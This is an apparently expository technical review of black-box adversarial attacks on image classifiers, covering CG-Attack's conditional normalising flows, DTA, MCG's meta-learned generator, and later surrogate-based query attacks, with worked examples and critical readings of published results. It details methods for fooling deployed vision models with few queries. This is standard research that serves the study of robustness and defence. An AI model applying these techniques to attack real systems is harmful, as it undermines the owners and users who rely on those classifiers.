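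That information may help more against adversarially trained targets. In *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020), Dolatabadi and colleagues attacked three such CIFAR-10 classifiers with an early version of AdvFlow. The attack succeeded on 40% to 41% of images, compared with 20% to 23% for NES and 46% to 48% for PGD with full access to the target. Against an ordinary classifier, both query attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images, and NES needed fewer queries.

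### How a conditional flow works

Feng and colleagues use c-Glow, a conditional version of an image-generating flow called Glow. It produces a perturbation in three steps:

1. Draw standard Gaussian noise $z$, with one number for each pixel value.
2. Stretch and shift the noise with the Gaussian parameters: $u=\mu+\sigma\odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
3. Pass $u$ through an invertible mapping, $\delta=g_{\phi,x}(u)$. The mapping parameters $\phi$ are network weights, which determine how the mapping depends on the benign input $x$.

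Because every step is invertible, the attacker can also start from any perturbation and work out which noise would have produced it. This gives the perturbation's density through the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log P_\theta(\delta\mid x)=\log \mathcal N(z;0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial\delta}\right|,\qquad\theta=(\phi,\mu,\sigma).$$

The first term is the log density of the noise. The second corrects for how the mapping stretches or squeezes space, since squeezing the same probability into a smaller space raises the density.

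If the mapping for a single pixel value in some image is $\delta=0.02u+0.01$, with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, then a perturbation of 0.03 comes from $u=1$, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.242. The mapping compresses the noise by a factor of 50, so the density at 0.03 is $0.242/0.02=12.1$. The density at the centre, 0.01, is 19.9.

Raising $\mu$ from 0 to 1 moves the centre of the distribution from 0.01 to 0.03 and increases the density at 0.03 from 12.1 to 19.9. For another image, the same weights might produce the mapping $\delta=-0.01u$, and the same change in $\mu$ would move the centre in the opposite direction, from 0 to −0.01. So $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the region of noise, while $\phi$ and $x$ determine which perturbations that region maps to. After training, CG-Attack keeps $\phi$ fixed and adjusts only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by querying the target.

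These one-dimensional mappings only turn one Gaussian into another. c-Glow gets more complicated shapes from coupling layers, which split the numbers into two halves. A coupling layer leaves the first half $v_1$ unchanged and uses it, together with features of the benign input, to compute a scale and a shift for the second:

$$v_2' = s(v_1,x)\odot v_2+b(v_1,x).$$

If $v_2=1$, $s=3$ and $b=0.5$, then $v_2'=3.5$. To invert this, the flow recomputes $s$ and $b$ from the unchanged $v_1$ and gets $(3.5-0.5)/3=1$. The scale $s$ and shift $b$ can be complicated functions of $v_1$, which lets the layer bend the shape of the distribution without becoming harder to invert. The determinant is the product of the scales. For an arbitrary mapping of 3,072 numbers, computing it would take on the order of 29 billion operations, since the number of operations grows with the cube of the dimension.

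Before each coupling layer, one layer rescales and shifts every channel and another mixes the channels, both using values computed from the benign input. These three layers form one step, and c-Glow has 24 steps in three blocks. It rearranges the numbers between blocks so that some blocks handle fine patterns and others coarse ones. Feng and colleagues also tried two and four blocks on CIFAR-10. With two blocks, the attack needed an average of 122 to 180 queries, depending on the target, compared with 30 to 82 with three. Four blocks did about as well as three.

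This design works less well on larger images. CG-Attack succeeded on only 61% to 73% of full-size ImageNet images. Feng and colleagues therefore had the flow generate only the lowest 1/64 of the perturbation's spatial frequencies, which is 2,352 numbers for a 224 by 224 image. This raised the success rate to between 97% and 100%. On CIFAR-10, discarding frequencies made the attack worse, probably because the images are already so small.

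### Fitting the flow to the energy distribution

Training has to make the flow's density $P_\theta$ resemble the energy density $P$. Feng and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)=\int P(\delta\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(\delta\mid x)}{P_\theta(\delta\mid x)}\,d\delta ,$$

which is zero only when the two agree. It is large when $P_\theta$ nearly omits something that is likely under $P$. The four perturbations from the earlier table show how this differs from minimising the expected loss, as NATTACK does.

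| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Expected loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, $\lambda=1$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Lopsided | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.20 |

The lopsided distribution has the best expected loss of the three but the worst KL divergence, because it almost never produces B. An attacker who expects some perturbations that work on the surrogate to fail on the target should want both A and B, since either may be the one that transfers.

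To reduce the divergence, Feng and colleagues derive its gradient with respect to the flow's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=-\,\mathbb E_{z}\Bigl[w\,(\nabla_\delta D)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\delta\Bigr],\qquad w=\frac{e^{-\lambda L}}{P_\theta(\delta\mid x)},\qquad D=-\lambda L-\log P_\theta(\delta\mid x).$$

Here $\delta$ is the flow's output for noise $z$. The gradient of $D$ pushes each draw towards lower loss on the surrogates and away from perturbations that the flow produces often. The second push keeps the draws spread out. The weight $w$ is largest for low-loss perturbations that the flow seldom produces. Each training step estimates the average from 32 draws.

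The formula also suggests that the slack is useful because it prolongs the push towards lower loss. With $\xi=20$, the push continues until the wrong class leads by 20, rather than vanishing as soon as a draw fools the surrogates, as it does with the plain margin loss.

The weight $w$ omits the normalising constant $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute for a real network. For one image, the omission is harmless because it only multiplies the gradient by a constant. Across images, it gives more influence to those that are easy to attack. In the four-perturbation example, $Z$ is 2.50. For a harder image with losses 2, 2, 3 and 3, it is 0.37, so the easier image counts nearly seven times as much. With $\lambda=20$ it would count more than $10^{17}$ times as much. Feng and colleagues rescale each training update to a standard length, which removes any factor shared by all 16 images in a batch, but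 not the differences between them. If the flow is flexible enough to fit every image at once, the weighting doesn't change the best solution, but a flow of limited size may fit the easy images better.

A harder problem is that the training draws come from the flow itself. Suppose that a region contains half of the energy distribution's probability for some image, but the flow produces a perturbation there only once in a thousand draws. A training step with 32 draws then has a 97% chance of missing the region. When a draw does land there, its weight is about a thousand times the usual one. The estimate is right on average, but the few steps that reach the region can change the flow abruptly. In theory, KL divergence heavily penalises missing a successful region, but the estimate includes that penalty only when a draw lands there. The surrogate's gradient helps by moving draws towards nearby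 successes, though not necessarily towards distant ones.

### Training on recorded perturbations, and targets that return only labels

The attacker could instead run PGD on a surrogate, record the perturbations $\delta_i$ that it finds for images $x_i$, and train the flow by maximum likelihood, which minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(\delta_i\mid x_i).$$

If the $\delta_i$ were draws from the energy distribution, this would estimate the same KL divergence up to a constant. But PGD doesn't sample from that distribution, and it often pushes many pixel values to the limit of the budget. A flow trained on its results therefore learns which perturbations PGD tends to find. These include rare successes that random draws would miss, but any successes PGD misses are absent from the flow's training data.

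DTA uses this second approach. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues collected PGD examples made on a ResNet-50. For ImageNet, they used a momentum method to attack an ensemble of three networks on about 30,000 images. They then trained a conditional flow on the results, conditioning it on a VGG-19 classifier's features of the benign input because raw pixels had worked poorly. The flow outputs a complete altered image, and DTA clips its difference from the original to the perturbation budget.

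If the fit were perfect, running the flow backwards on the recorded examples would give standard Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues found that the noise had a different mean and spread, possibly because they had too few examples. Drawing from a Gaussian with the measured $\mu$ and $\sigma$ worked better, so they used the same values for all inputs.

At attack time, DTA draws a perturbation, submits the perturbed image, and draws again if the predicted label is still correct. It uses the model's prediction only to decide when to stop. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

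| Target | Success within 100 queries | Success within 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.4% | 73.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 75.1% | 79.1% |

Four hundred extra draws raised success by only about four percentage points. If all the images had been equally vulnerable, that many draws would have fooled the target on nearly all of them. The failures are evidently concentrated on images for which the distribution contains almost no successful perturbations. One of DTA's training losses may make this worse, because it pulls every random draw for an image towards a single recorded example.

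Even so, DTA did much better at this budget than RayS, another label-only search, which succeeded on 38.0% of images against VGG-16 within 500 queries. When Liu and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget, the two were almost equal, at 80.6% and 80.3%. DTA's advantage is therefore greatest when the attacker has few queries and a small perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues say DTA needs only one query in most cases. The median was 1 against VGG-16 at the larger budget, but at the smaller budget it was between 3 and 5 for all three targets, counting only successful attacks.

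*Boosting Black-Box Attack to Deep Neural Networks With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024), a later paper by the same group, uses a conditional diffusion model, another kind of image generator, to reduce the number of queries.

### How well the assumptions hold

Conditioning the distribution on the input makes sense only if successful perturbations differ between inputs. Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 random perturbations that fooled a ResNet-110 on each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then tried them on the other images, where most rarely worked. This supports conditioning on the input, although universal perturbations are exceptions.

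They also tested whether the energy formula describes the real distribution of successes. For each of four images, they sampled perturbations uniformly within the budget until 100,000 had succeeded against the surrogate, and estimated the density of these successes by placing a small bump of probability on each. When they compared pairs of perturbations, the one with the higher estimated density also had the lower loss, measured with the slack, in more than 90% of pairs.

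This test supports the exponential formula less than it seems to, because comparing pairs checks only their order. Any formula in which density falls as loss rises would pass. Feng and colleagues also drew the perturbations uniformly, so the true density was the same for all successes. The estimated density could differ only because of sampling noise and because successes deep inside a successful region have more neighbours than those near its edge. The test therefore mostly shows that the loss is lower deep inside such a region, which is to be expected. It also requires images on which random noise succeeds fairly often. If noise succeeded once in a million draws, collecting 100,000 successes would take about 100 billion draws.

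Feng and colleagues used the same kind of density estimate and found that c-Glow matched the successful perturbations much more closely than a Gaussian did. But they fitted the Gaussian with NES, which minimizes expected loss and doesn't try to cover all successful perturbations. A Gaussian fitted directly to the recorded successes would have been a fairer comparison.

CG-Attack also assumes that the mapping parameters $\phi$ are similar for different classifiers, so that an attacker can learn them on surrogates. For each CIFAR-10 target, Feng and colleagues trained one flow on the target and another on the three remaining networks, gave both the same Gaussian, and summed the KL divergences between the resulting distributions in both directions. The sum was between 48 and 91. Adding random noise of at most 1% of the largest parameter in each layer raised it to between 225 and 387. The two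 flows therefore produce fairly similar distributions, at least for classifiers trained on the same images.

The most direct test draws one perturbation from a flow trained on the other three networks and submits it to the target. This succeeded on 74.9% of images for ResNet, 84.1% for DenseNet, 84.5% for VGG and 92.1% for PyramidNet. The flow transfers well, but these rates don't measure how much of the success comes from having a distribution. An ordinary transfer attack using the same three networks as surrogates would be the natural comparison, since it also submits one perturbation per image.

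A flow is continuous and invertible, so even a perfectly trained one can stretch and bend a Gaussian but can't split it. If the successful perturbations around an image form two separate regions, the flow must either leave one out or connect them with a thin bridge of perturbations that fail. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with ensembles trained to have diverse members, where modeling the successful perturbations may require a mixture of several Gaussians instead of one.

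## Fitting the distribution to one input by querying the target

When a single draw from the flow doesn't fool the target, the attacker has to change the distribution. CG-Attack uses partial transfer, which keeps the surrogates' mapping $\phi$ and fits only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the target's scores, separately for each image.

In partial transfer, the attacker reuses most of the flow's weights from the surrogates, because a flow has far too many weights to fit with a few hundred queries. The attacker then fits the rest by querying the target, since reusing every weight would leave the distribution wrong wherever the target differs from the surrogates.

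### The query loop

CG-Attack searches with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a standard method for minimising a function without its gradient. The search starts from the mean that the flow learned on the surrogates, with every standard deviation set to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw 20 noise vectors from the Gaussian and pass each through the flow to get a perturbation for the current image.
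2. Add each perturbation to the image, query the target and compute the margin loss.
3. If any loss is zero, stop and return that perturbed image.
4. Otherwise, update $\mu$ and $\sigma$ using the 10 draws with the lowest losses.

Each round takes 20 queries, so a budget of 10,000 allows 500 rounds.

Suppose the noise has one dimension, the flow's mapping for the current image is again $\delta=0.02u+0.01$, and the attacker makes three draws per round and keeps two. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, all three perturbations are within the budget.

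| Draw $u$ | Perturbation | Margin loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.01 | 1.5 | No |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Yes |

No loss is zero, so the search continues. Averaging the best two draws moves the mean to (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, and the centre of the perturbation distribution moves to 0.03. CMA-ES can also give better draws more weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the mean would move to 1.33. Only the order of the losses affects the new mean, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

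CMA-ES also adjusts the spread. It keeps a running sum $p$ of the mean's recent moves, in which older moves count for less, and compares the length of $p$ with the length to expect from random moves:

$$\sigma\leftarrow\sigma\,\exp\Bigl[\frac{c}{d}\Bigl(\frac{\|p\|}{\mathbb E\|\mathcal N(0,I)\|}-1\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants. In one dimension, the expected length is about 0.8. If $p$ has length 1.2 and $c/d=0.5$, the mean has been moving steadily in one direction, and $\sigma$ grows by 28%. If successive moves cancel and $p$ has length 0.4, $\sigma$ shrinks by 22%.

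Another rule gives each entry of the noise its own standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, the attack then fits 3,072 means and 3,072 standard deviations from only 20 losses per round. This can work because the attacker doesn't need the best value of every parameter. If the loss falls steadily along one direction in the noise and is flat along all the others, the best 10 of 20 random draws lie, on average, 0.77 standard deviations along the useful direction, however many dimensions there are. Each round moves the mean about that far. The mean also moves at random in the other directions, which does no harm as long as the loss is flat there.

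### The limits of a fixed mapping

Partial transfer depends on the assumption that $\phi$ is similar for different classifiers. Feng and colleagues tested this in their supplement using single draws and KL divergences. Their results suggest that flows for classifiers trained on the same images produce similar perturbations. The results are weaker evidence that the flows' weights are similar, because two networks with very different weights can have the same output.

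The attack can work without similar weights, as long as there are some $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for which the surrogates' mapping produces perturbations that often fool the target.

To see how this could fail, take an image with two pixel values and a flow with the mapping

$$\delta_1=u_1,\qquad \delta_2=u_1^2+0.1\,u_2 ,$$

in arbitrary units. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the perturbations lie near a U-shaped curve. Changing $\mu$ slides the distribution along the curve or moves the curve up and down, and changing $\sigma$ makes the band of perturbations longer or wider. Neither can turn the curve upside down. If the target's successful perturbations lie near the inverted curve $\delta_2=-\delta_1^2$, the search can still reach one of them, such as (1, −1), because the mapping is invertible. But that perturbation requires $u_2=-20$, which is 20 standard deviations from the starting point. At 0.77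 per round, the search would need about 26 rounds, or 520 queries, if the spread stayed the same.

Feng and colleagues also tried fitting more of the flow. The ranges below cover their four CIFAR-10 targets.

| Adjusted by querying the target | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one draw) | 74.9–92.1% | 1 |
| $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 99.9–100% | 30–82 |
| $\mu$, $\sigma$ and the flow's first layer | 97.2–99.5% | 108–134 |
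| $\mu$, $\sigma$ and the whole flow | 82.4–87.5% | 386–528 |

Against PyramidNet, adjusting the whole flow succeeded 85.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a single draw from the unadjusted flow. This is probably because an evolution strategy draws its candidate weights at random, and small random changes to the weights are enough to alter the distribution a lot. Even the first candidates would then be distorted versions of the trained flow. If so, the experiment shows that this search is a poor way to fit a flow's weights with few queries, but well-fitted weights could still be as good as the unadjusted ones or better.

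Feng and colleagues suggest that a defender could try to disrupt the fitting by adding random noise to every query. In the one-dimensional example, if noise changed the measured loss at −1 from 1.5 to 1.0 and the loss at 0 from 0.8 to 1.1, the attacker would keep −1 and 2, and the mean would move to 0.5 instead of 1. Feng and colleagues also suggest training the target on perturbations drawn from the flow, but they test neither idea.

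### When the surrogates differ from the target

Surrogate bias can make a flow less useful on a different target, but the flow may still help the attack. Negative transfer occurs when knowledge borrowed from the surrogate makes an attack less effective than the same search without it.

Feng and colleagues expect their flow to work well even when the target and surrogates have different class labels, because it outputs perturbations, not labels. An attacker can apply it to images of classes that no surrogate was trained on. But the loss used to train the flow depends on the surrogates' classes, so the perturbations it tends to produce may still be less effective against the target.

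They measured the effect of surrogate bias on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using three networks as surrogates for the fourth. In the closed-set test, all four networks had the same training images. For the open-set tests, they trained the surrogates on one half of the training set and the target on the other. They split the set either within each class, so that only the images differed, or by class, so that the surrogates and the target had no classes in common. Each cell gives the mean number of queries, the median in parentheses and the success rate.

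| Target | Same training images | Different images, same classes | Different images and classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.6 (1), 100% | 123.4 (21), 100% | 103.5 (21), 98.8% |
| DenseNet | 43.3 (1), 100% | 88.5 (1), 100% | 132.3 (21), 98.2% |
| VGG | 56.4 (1), 99.9% | 127.9 (41), 98.2% | 136.8 (21), 98.4% |
| PyramidNet | 30.1 (1), 100% | 61.1 (1), 99.1% | 109.6 (21), 99.2% |

Surrogate bias raised the number of queries much more than it lowered the success rate. Averaged over the four targets, the mean number of queries rose from 53 to 100 when the training images differed and to 121 when the classes differed too, while success never fell below 98.2%. This is partly because each attack was allowed 10,000 queries before it counted as a failure, so slow attacks could still succeed.

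The increase in queries probably understates the effect of the bias, because the targets also changed between tests. SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, needed fewer queries against three of the four targets when the classes were split, so those targets were probably easier to attack. CG-Attack needed 40% to 81% fewer queries than SignHunter in the closed-set test, but only 12% to 25% fewer when the surrogates had been trained on different classes.

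We can also estimate from the query counts how much the fitting contributes. Nearly all the medians reported for CG-Attack are one more than a multiple of 20, so the attack evidently tries one draw alone before the first full round of 20. If that draw succeeded as often in the closed-set test as in the supplement's test, the images it failed on took about 270 to 370 queries each on average, or 13 to 18 rounds. These images took the most queries on average against PyramidNet, even though PyramidNet had the lowest mean over all images, so its low mean comes from frequent success on the first draw rather than from fast fitting.

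Most of CG-Attack's advantage over a plain search seems to come from the flow. In the closed-set test, NES with an ordinary Gaussian needed 169 to 385 queries on average and succeeded on 91.2% to 95.9% of images. When Feng and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with NES but kept the flow, the attack needed 58 to 85 queries and succeeded on 97.9% to 100%.

TREMBA, which also searches with NES, may have suffered from negative transfer. Against the ResNet in the closed-set test, it needed 121 queries, compared with 169 for plain NES, and had about the same success rate. When the training images differed, it needed 247 queries, compared with 225 for plain NES, and succeeded slightly less often.

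The comparisons with other methods on different classes are less reliable. For TREMBA and MetaAttack, another attack that uses surrogates, all 24 published ImageNet figures are identical to the CIFAR-10 ones, although the images and networks differed. One of the two sets is presumably a copying error.

CG-Attack's advantage nearly disappears in targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Across two target classes and four networks, it averaged 3,532 to 4,491 queries and succeeded on 90.5% to 93.2% of images. SignHunter averaged 3,830 to 4,539 queries and succeeded on 91.9% to 94.3%. A flow trained on surrogates is evidently less useful when the attacker needs a specific wrong class.

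### Adversarially trained targets

Feng and colleagues also attacked one adversarially trained classifier for each dataset, first with ordinary surrogates and then with an adversarially trained one. The table lists success rates and mean queries.

| Target | SignHunter | CG-Attack, ordinary surrogates | CG-Attack, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.1%, 986 | 58.5%, 790 | 64.3%, 606 |
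| ImageNet | 60.1%, 1,585 | 63.3%, 1,374 | 72.1%, 1,305 |

Here the mismatch between surrogate and target both lowers the success rate and raises the number of queries. With ordinary surrogates, CG-Attack succeeded on only slightly more CIFAR-10 images than SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, so most of its successes probably depended on the search rather than on the mapping learned from the surrogate. A robust surrogate raised success by 5.8 and 8.8 percentage points. This fits with *RobustBlack*, which found that the gradients of robust targets are more similar to those of robust surrogates. Even with a robust surrogate, the attack failed on more than a quarter of the ImageNet images and more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images.

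### Later attacks with learned priors

When Feng and colleagues published these results in 2022, attackers were already using queries to the target to correct what they had learned from surrogate models. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), Cheng, Dong and colleagues used a surrogate's gradient to guide random queries and derived how much weight to give that gradient.

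An attacker may not need a flow to get very low query counts. In *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) step along a surrogate's gradient, or in the opposite direction, and keep the step if the target's scores improve. If no surrogate's gradient helps, they try gradients of randomly weighted sums of a surrogate's class scores until one does. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, their attack fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of ImageNet images with a median of 6 queries. Without the random fallback, it succeeded on only 58.55%. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, so these counts aren't directly comparable with CG-Attack's.

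Their experiments also support fitting the search to each input. They built a fixed set of search directions from gradients at many images, and it worked no better than a generic set of low-frequency patterns. Surrogate gradients computed at the current image were far more efficient than either. They also found that a competing attack's median query count against VGG-16 fell from 117 to 15 when they made its steps ten times as long. Comparisons between attacks, including those with CG-Attack, can therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned each method.

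BASES, the method proposed in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), adjusts fewer parameters than CG-Attack because it fits only the weight given to each surrogate. It achieved success rates above 90% in targeted attacks with as few as 3 queries. The ensemble must be diverse enough that some choice of weights produces a perturbation that fools the target.

The clearest evidence of negative transfer comes from Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*. They model the target's loss $f$ as $\lambda$ times the surrogate's loss $f'$ plus a correction learned from queries. A theoretical bound on the search's error is proportional to $\|f-\lambda f'\|$, which measures how different the two functions are. If $f$ and $f'$ have equal norms and $c$ is the cosine between them, then

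$$\|f-f'\|^2=2(1-c)\|f\|^2,\qquad \min_\lambda\|f-\lambda f'\|^2=(1-c^2)\|f\|^2 .$$

Using the surrogate at full strength, with $\lambda=1$, therefore improves the bound only if $c$ is greater than 0.5. With the best $\lambda$, any similarity improves the bound, and an unrelated surrogate doesn't worsen it. The attacker doesn't know $f$, so it has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from earlier queries. In the paper's ImageNet tests, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 1,000 queries allowed per image, the choice of $\lambda$ made a large difference.

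| Target | Success with no surrogate | With $\lambda=1$ | With fitted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 89.2% | 60.8% | 91.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% | 78.7% | 98.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.5% | 43.9% | 83.6% |

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, $\lambda=1$ reduced the mean number of queries from 81–93 to 14–25, with success rates of at least 99.7%. The fitted $\lambda$ was about 0.8 after five rounds on CIFAR-10 and about 0.4 on ImageNet, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 classifiers resembled their surrogate more closely. CIFAR-10 may therefore be an easy test for attacks that use surrogates, including CG-Attack. CG-Attack has no equivalent of $\lambda$, so every draw goes through the surrogates' mapping, even if that mapping suits the target badly.

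Surrogates can also help when the target returns only labels. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure how far an image must move in a given direction before its label changes. They then combine surrogate gradients with random directions to estimate how to change that direction to shorten this distance. In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, their attack used queries more efficiently than 11 others.

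*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) lists CG-Attack among methods that depend on transfer from surrogates or on extra training. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids surrogate classifiers because these may differ too much from the target. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. The attack starts from a noisy version of the benign input, queries the target after each step and pushes the intermediate image towards a wrong class.

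With 720 queries per image, the method reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack that relied on transfer alone. The transfer attacks did not query the target, so we can infer little from this result about how the method would compare with CG-Attack. Chen and colleagues set no perturbation budget for the final image and judge it by how natural it looks.

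## Learning from earlier attacks to adapt to each input and target

CG-Attack fits $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each image, so it doesn't use the target's outputs from earlier attacks. Yin and colleagues designed the Meta Conditional Generator (MCG) to use them. MCG is also a c-Glow conditional flow. It adapts to each new image and uses the recorded outputs to adapt to the target. It provides a better starting point for another attack, such as NES or CG-Attack, which then searches for the perturbation.

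The idea comes from meta-learning, which trains a system on many small learning problems, called tasks, so that it can learn a new one from little data. In MCG, each task is to learn a generator whose perturbations fool a given model on one image. Yin and colleagues use a surrogate model for this training, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

### Meta-training on a surrogate

Yin and colleagues first run PGD on the surrogate for 50 steps per image and fit the flow to the resulting perturbations by maximum likelihood, much as Liu and colleagues do in DTA. Yin and colleagues then continue training with the surrogate's margin loss, using Reptile. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced Reptile as a simple way to learn starting weights that adapt quickly.

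Reptile has an inner and an outer update. In the inner update, the algorithm copies the generator's weights $\phi$ once for each image in a batch and trains each copy on its own image for $k$ steps, which gives weights $\phi_i$. Each step draws one perturbation, adds it to the image and computes the loss on the surrogate. The outer update then moves the shared weights towards the average of the trained copies:

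$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\beta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\phi).$$

Yin and colleagues use batches of $n=16$ images and $k=4$ inner steps.

Suppose the generator has a single weight, which starts at 0, and the batch has two images with losses $\tfrac12(\phi-4)^2$ and $(\phi+1)^2$, which are minimized at 4 and −1. With two gradient steps of size 0.5, the first image's copy of the weight moves from 0 to 2 and then to 3. The second image's copy reaches −1 in one step and stays there. The changes of +3 and −1 average to 1, so an outer step with $\beta=0.5$ moves the shared weight to 0.5.

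If each copy took only one inner step, Reptile would be ordinary gradient descent on the average loss and would settle at a weight of 0.67. With two inner steps, it settles at 1.14. This weight is slightly worse before any adaptation, with a total loss of 8.67 instead of 8.33, but after two steps of adaptation to each image, its total loss is 0.26 instead of 0.35.

Nichol and colleagues illustrate the same difference with sine waves of random height and phase. The average of these waves is zero, so a network that minimises the average loss learns only to output zero. A network trained with Reptile also outputs roughly zero at first, but it can then fit a new wave from ten points in 32 gradient steps.

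They also worked out what the extra steps contribute. For $k$ plain gradient steps of size $\alpha$, the expected Reptile gradient is approximately

$$k\,\bar g-\tfrac12k(k-1)\,\alpha\,h .$$

The term with $\bar g$ lowers the average loss, and the term with $h$ moves the weights toward values where gradients from different batches of the same task agree. In MCG, the batches within a task are different random draws for one image, so the $h$ term should favour weights for which a step that lowers the loss on one draw also lowers it on the others.

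With $k=4$, the coefficient of $h$ is only $1.5\alpha$ times that of $\bar g$, and Yin and colleagues set the inner learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.0003. The formula isn't exact here because they use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Still, such small inner updates may make their training behave much like ordinary training on the average loss.

Their outer rate, 0.0006, is also surprisingly small. Four Adam steps change a weight by at most about 0.0012, so the outer update as written would change that weight by less than 0.000001 per batch. They probably pass the average change to an optimiser such as Adam, an option that Nichol and colleagues mention.

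The choice of meta-learning algorithm mattered little in most tests. Yin and colleagues replaced Reptile with MAML, which differentiates through the inner steps and needs more memory. The mean number of queries in the subsequent attack changed by less than 3 on three of four CIFAR-10 targets, but rose from 58 to 107 on the fourth, VGG-19.

### Three stages at attack time

The inner update needs gradients, so Yin and colleagues use the surrogate in place of the target, in three stages:

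1. **Fit the surrogate to the target's past answers.** The attacker keeps the target's outputs for earlier images, both benign and perturbed, and retrains the surrogate's last three layers to reproduce them.
2. **Adapt the generator to the new image.** The attacker repeats the inner update on this image, using the fitted surrogate.
3. **Start a query attack.** NES and CG-Attack draw samples, so they take the adapted generator as their initial distribution. Attacks that improve a single perturbation, such as SignHunter and SimBA, start from one draw. The attacker records the target's answers for use on later images.

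If $f$ is the target and $g$ the surrogate, the loss in the first stage is

$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(g(x+\delta),f(x+\delta)\bigr)+\mathrm{CE}\bigl(g(x),f(x)\bigr),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy with the target's probabilities as labels. Suppose the target gives a perturbed cat a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, while the surrogate gives 90% and 10%. The first term is then 0.98. It falls to its minimum of 0.67 when the surrogate also gives 60% and 40%. For the new image, the attacker has no perturbed version yet and uses only the second term.

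That term requires the target's output for the unaltered image, which takes a query. Yin and colleagues report medians of 1 query for this full procedure, so their counts evidently exclude that query.

### Where the gain comes from

These are the first-query success rates for untargeted attacks on four ImageNet classifiers.

| Starting perturbation | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | WRN-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
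| From a flow fitted to PGD perturbations | 35.2% | 46.1% | – | – |
| From the meta-trained generator, without adaptation | 56.8% | 70.0% | 49.5% | 26.4% |
| After adaptation to each input | 57.9% | 70.4% | 50.1% | 26.4% |
| After adaptation with a fitted surrogate | 60.1% | 71.3% | 51.3% | 30.0% |

Yin and colleagues published these rates in separate comparisons. Two of the comparisons probably share one setup, because both use PGD for pretraining and both give the same rates for adaptation to each input on ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

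Meta-training accounts for most of the improvement over the flow, 21.6 of 24.9 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 23.9 of 25.2 on VGG-16. Adapting the generator to each input adds at most 1.1 points and fitting the surrogate adds 0.9 to 3.6, gains that may not exceed sampling error.

But the meta-training phase adds both Reptile and the margin loss, whereas the flow learned only to imitate PGD's perturbations. Yin and colleagues didn't train a generator on the margin loss without Reptile, so their experiment doesn't isolate Reptile's contribution. The tiny gain from adaptation suggests that most of meta-training's benefit came from the loss, since Reptile is meant to make adaptation effective.

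The tiny gain also means that any tailoring to individual images comes mostly from giving the generator the image as input. How much tailoring there is remains unclear. Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations tend to be nearly symmetric, diamond-like patterns, which resemble the stripes that Jetley and colleagues could use to fool a network on almost any picture. The patterns do vary between images, but a single pattern might do nearly as well as the generator. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbation from VGG-19 fooled five other networks on more than half of the images with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, although the networks and the definition of success differed. The obvious test would be a version of MCG whose generator does not receive the image.

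The gain seems to come from a different source when it is measured in queries. The next figures are for the Square attack, which changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that lower the loss.

| Start of the Square attack | Mean queries, ResNet-18 | Mean queries, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual start | 72.8 | 82.6 |
| A flow fitted to PGD perturbations | 48.6 | 39.1 |
| MCG adapted to each input | 35.3 | 30.0 |
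| MCG with a fitted surrogate | 31.7 | 24.8 |

The flow alone accounts for 59% of the total saving on ResNet-18 and 75% on VGG-16. Meta-training makes the first guess succeed more often, but a failed guess from the simpler flow evidently still gives the search a useful starting point.

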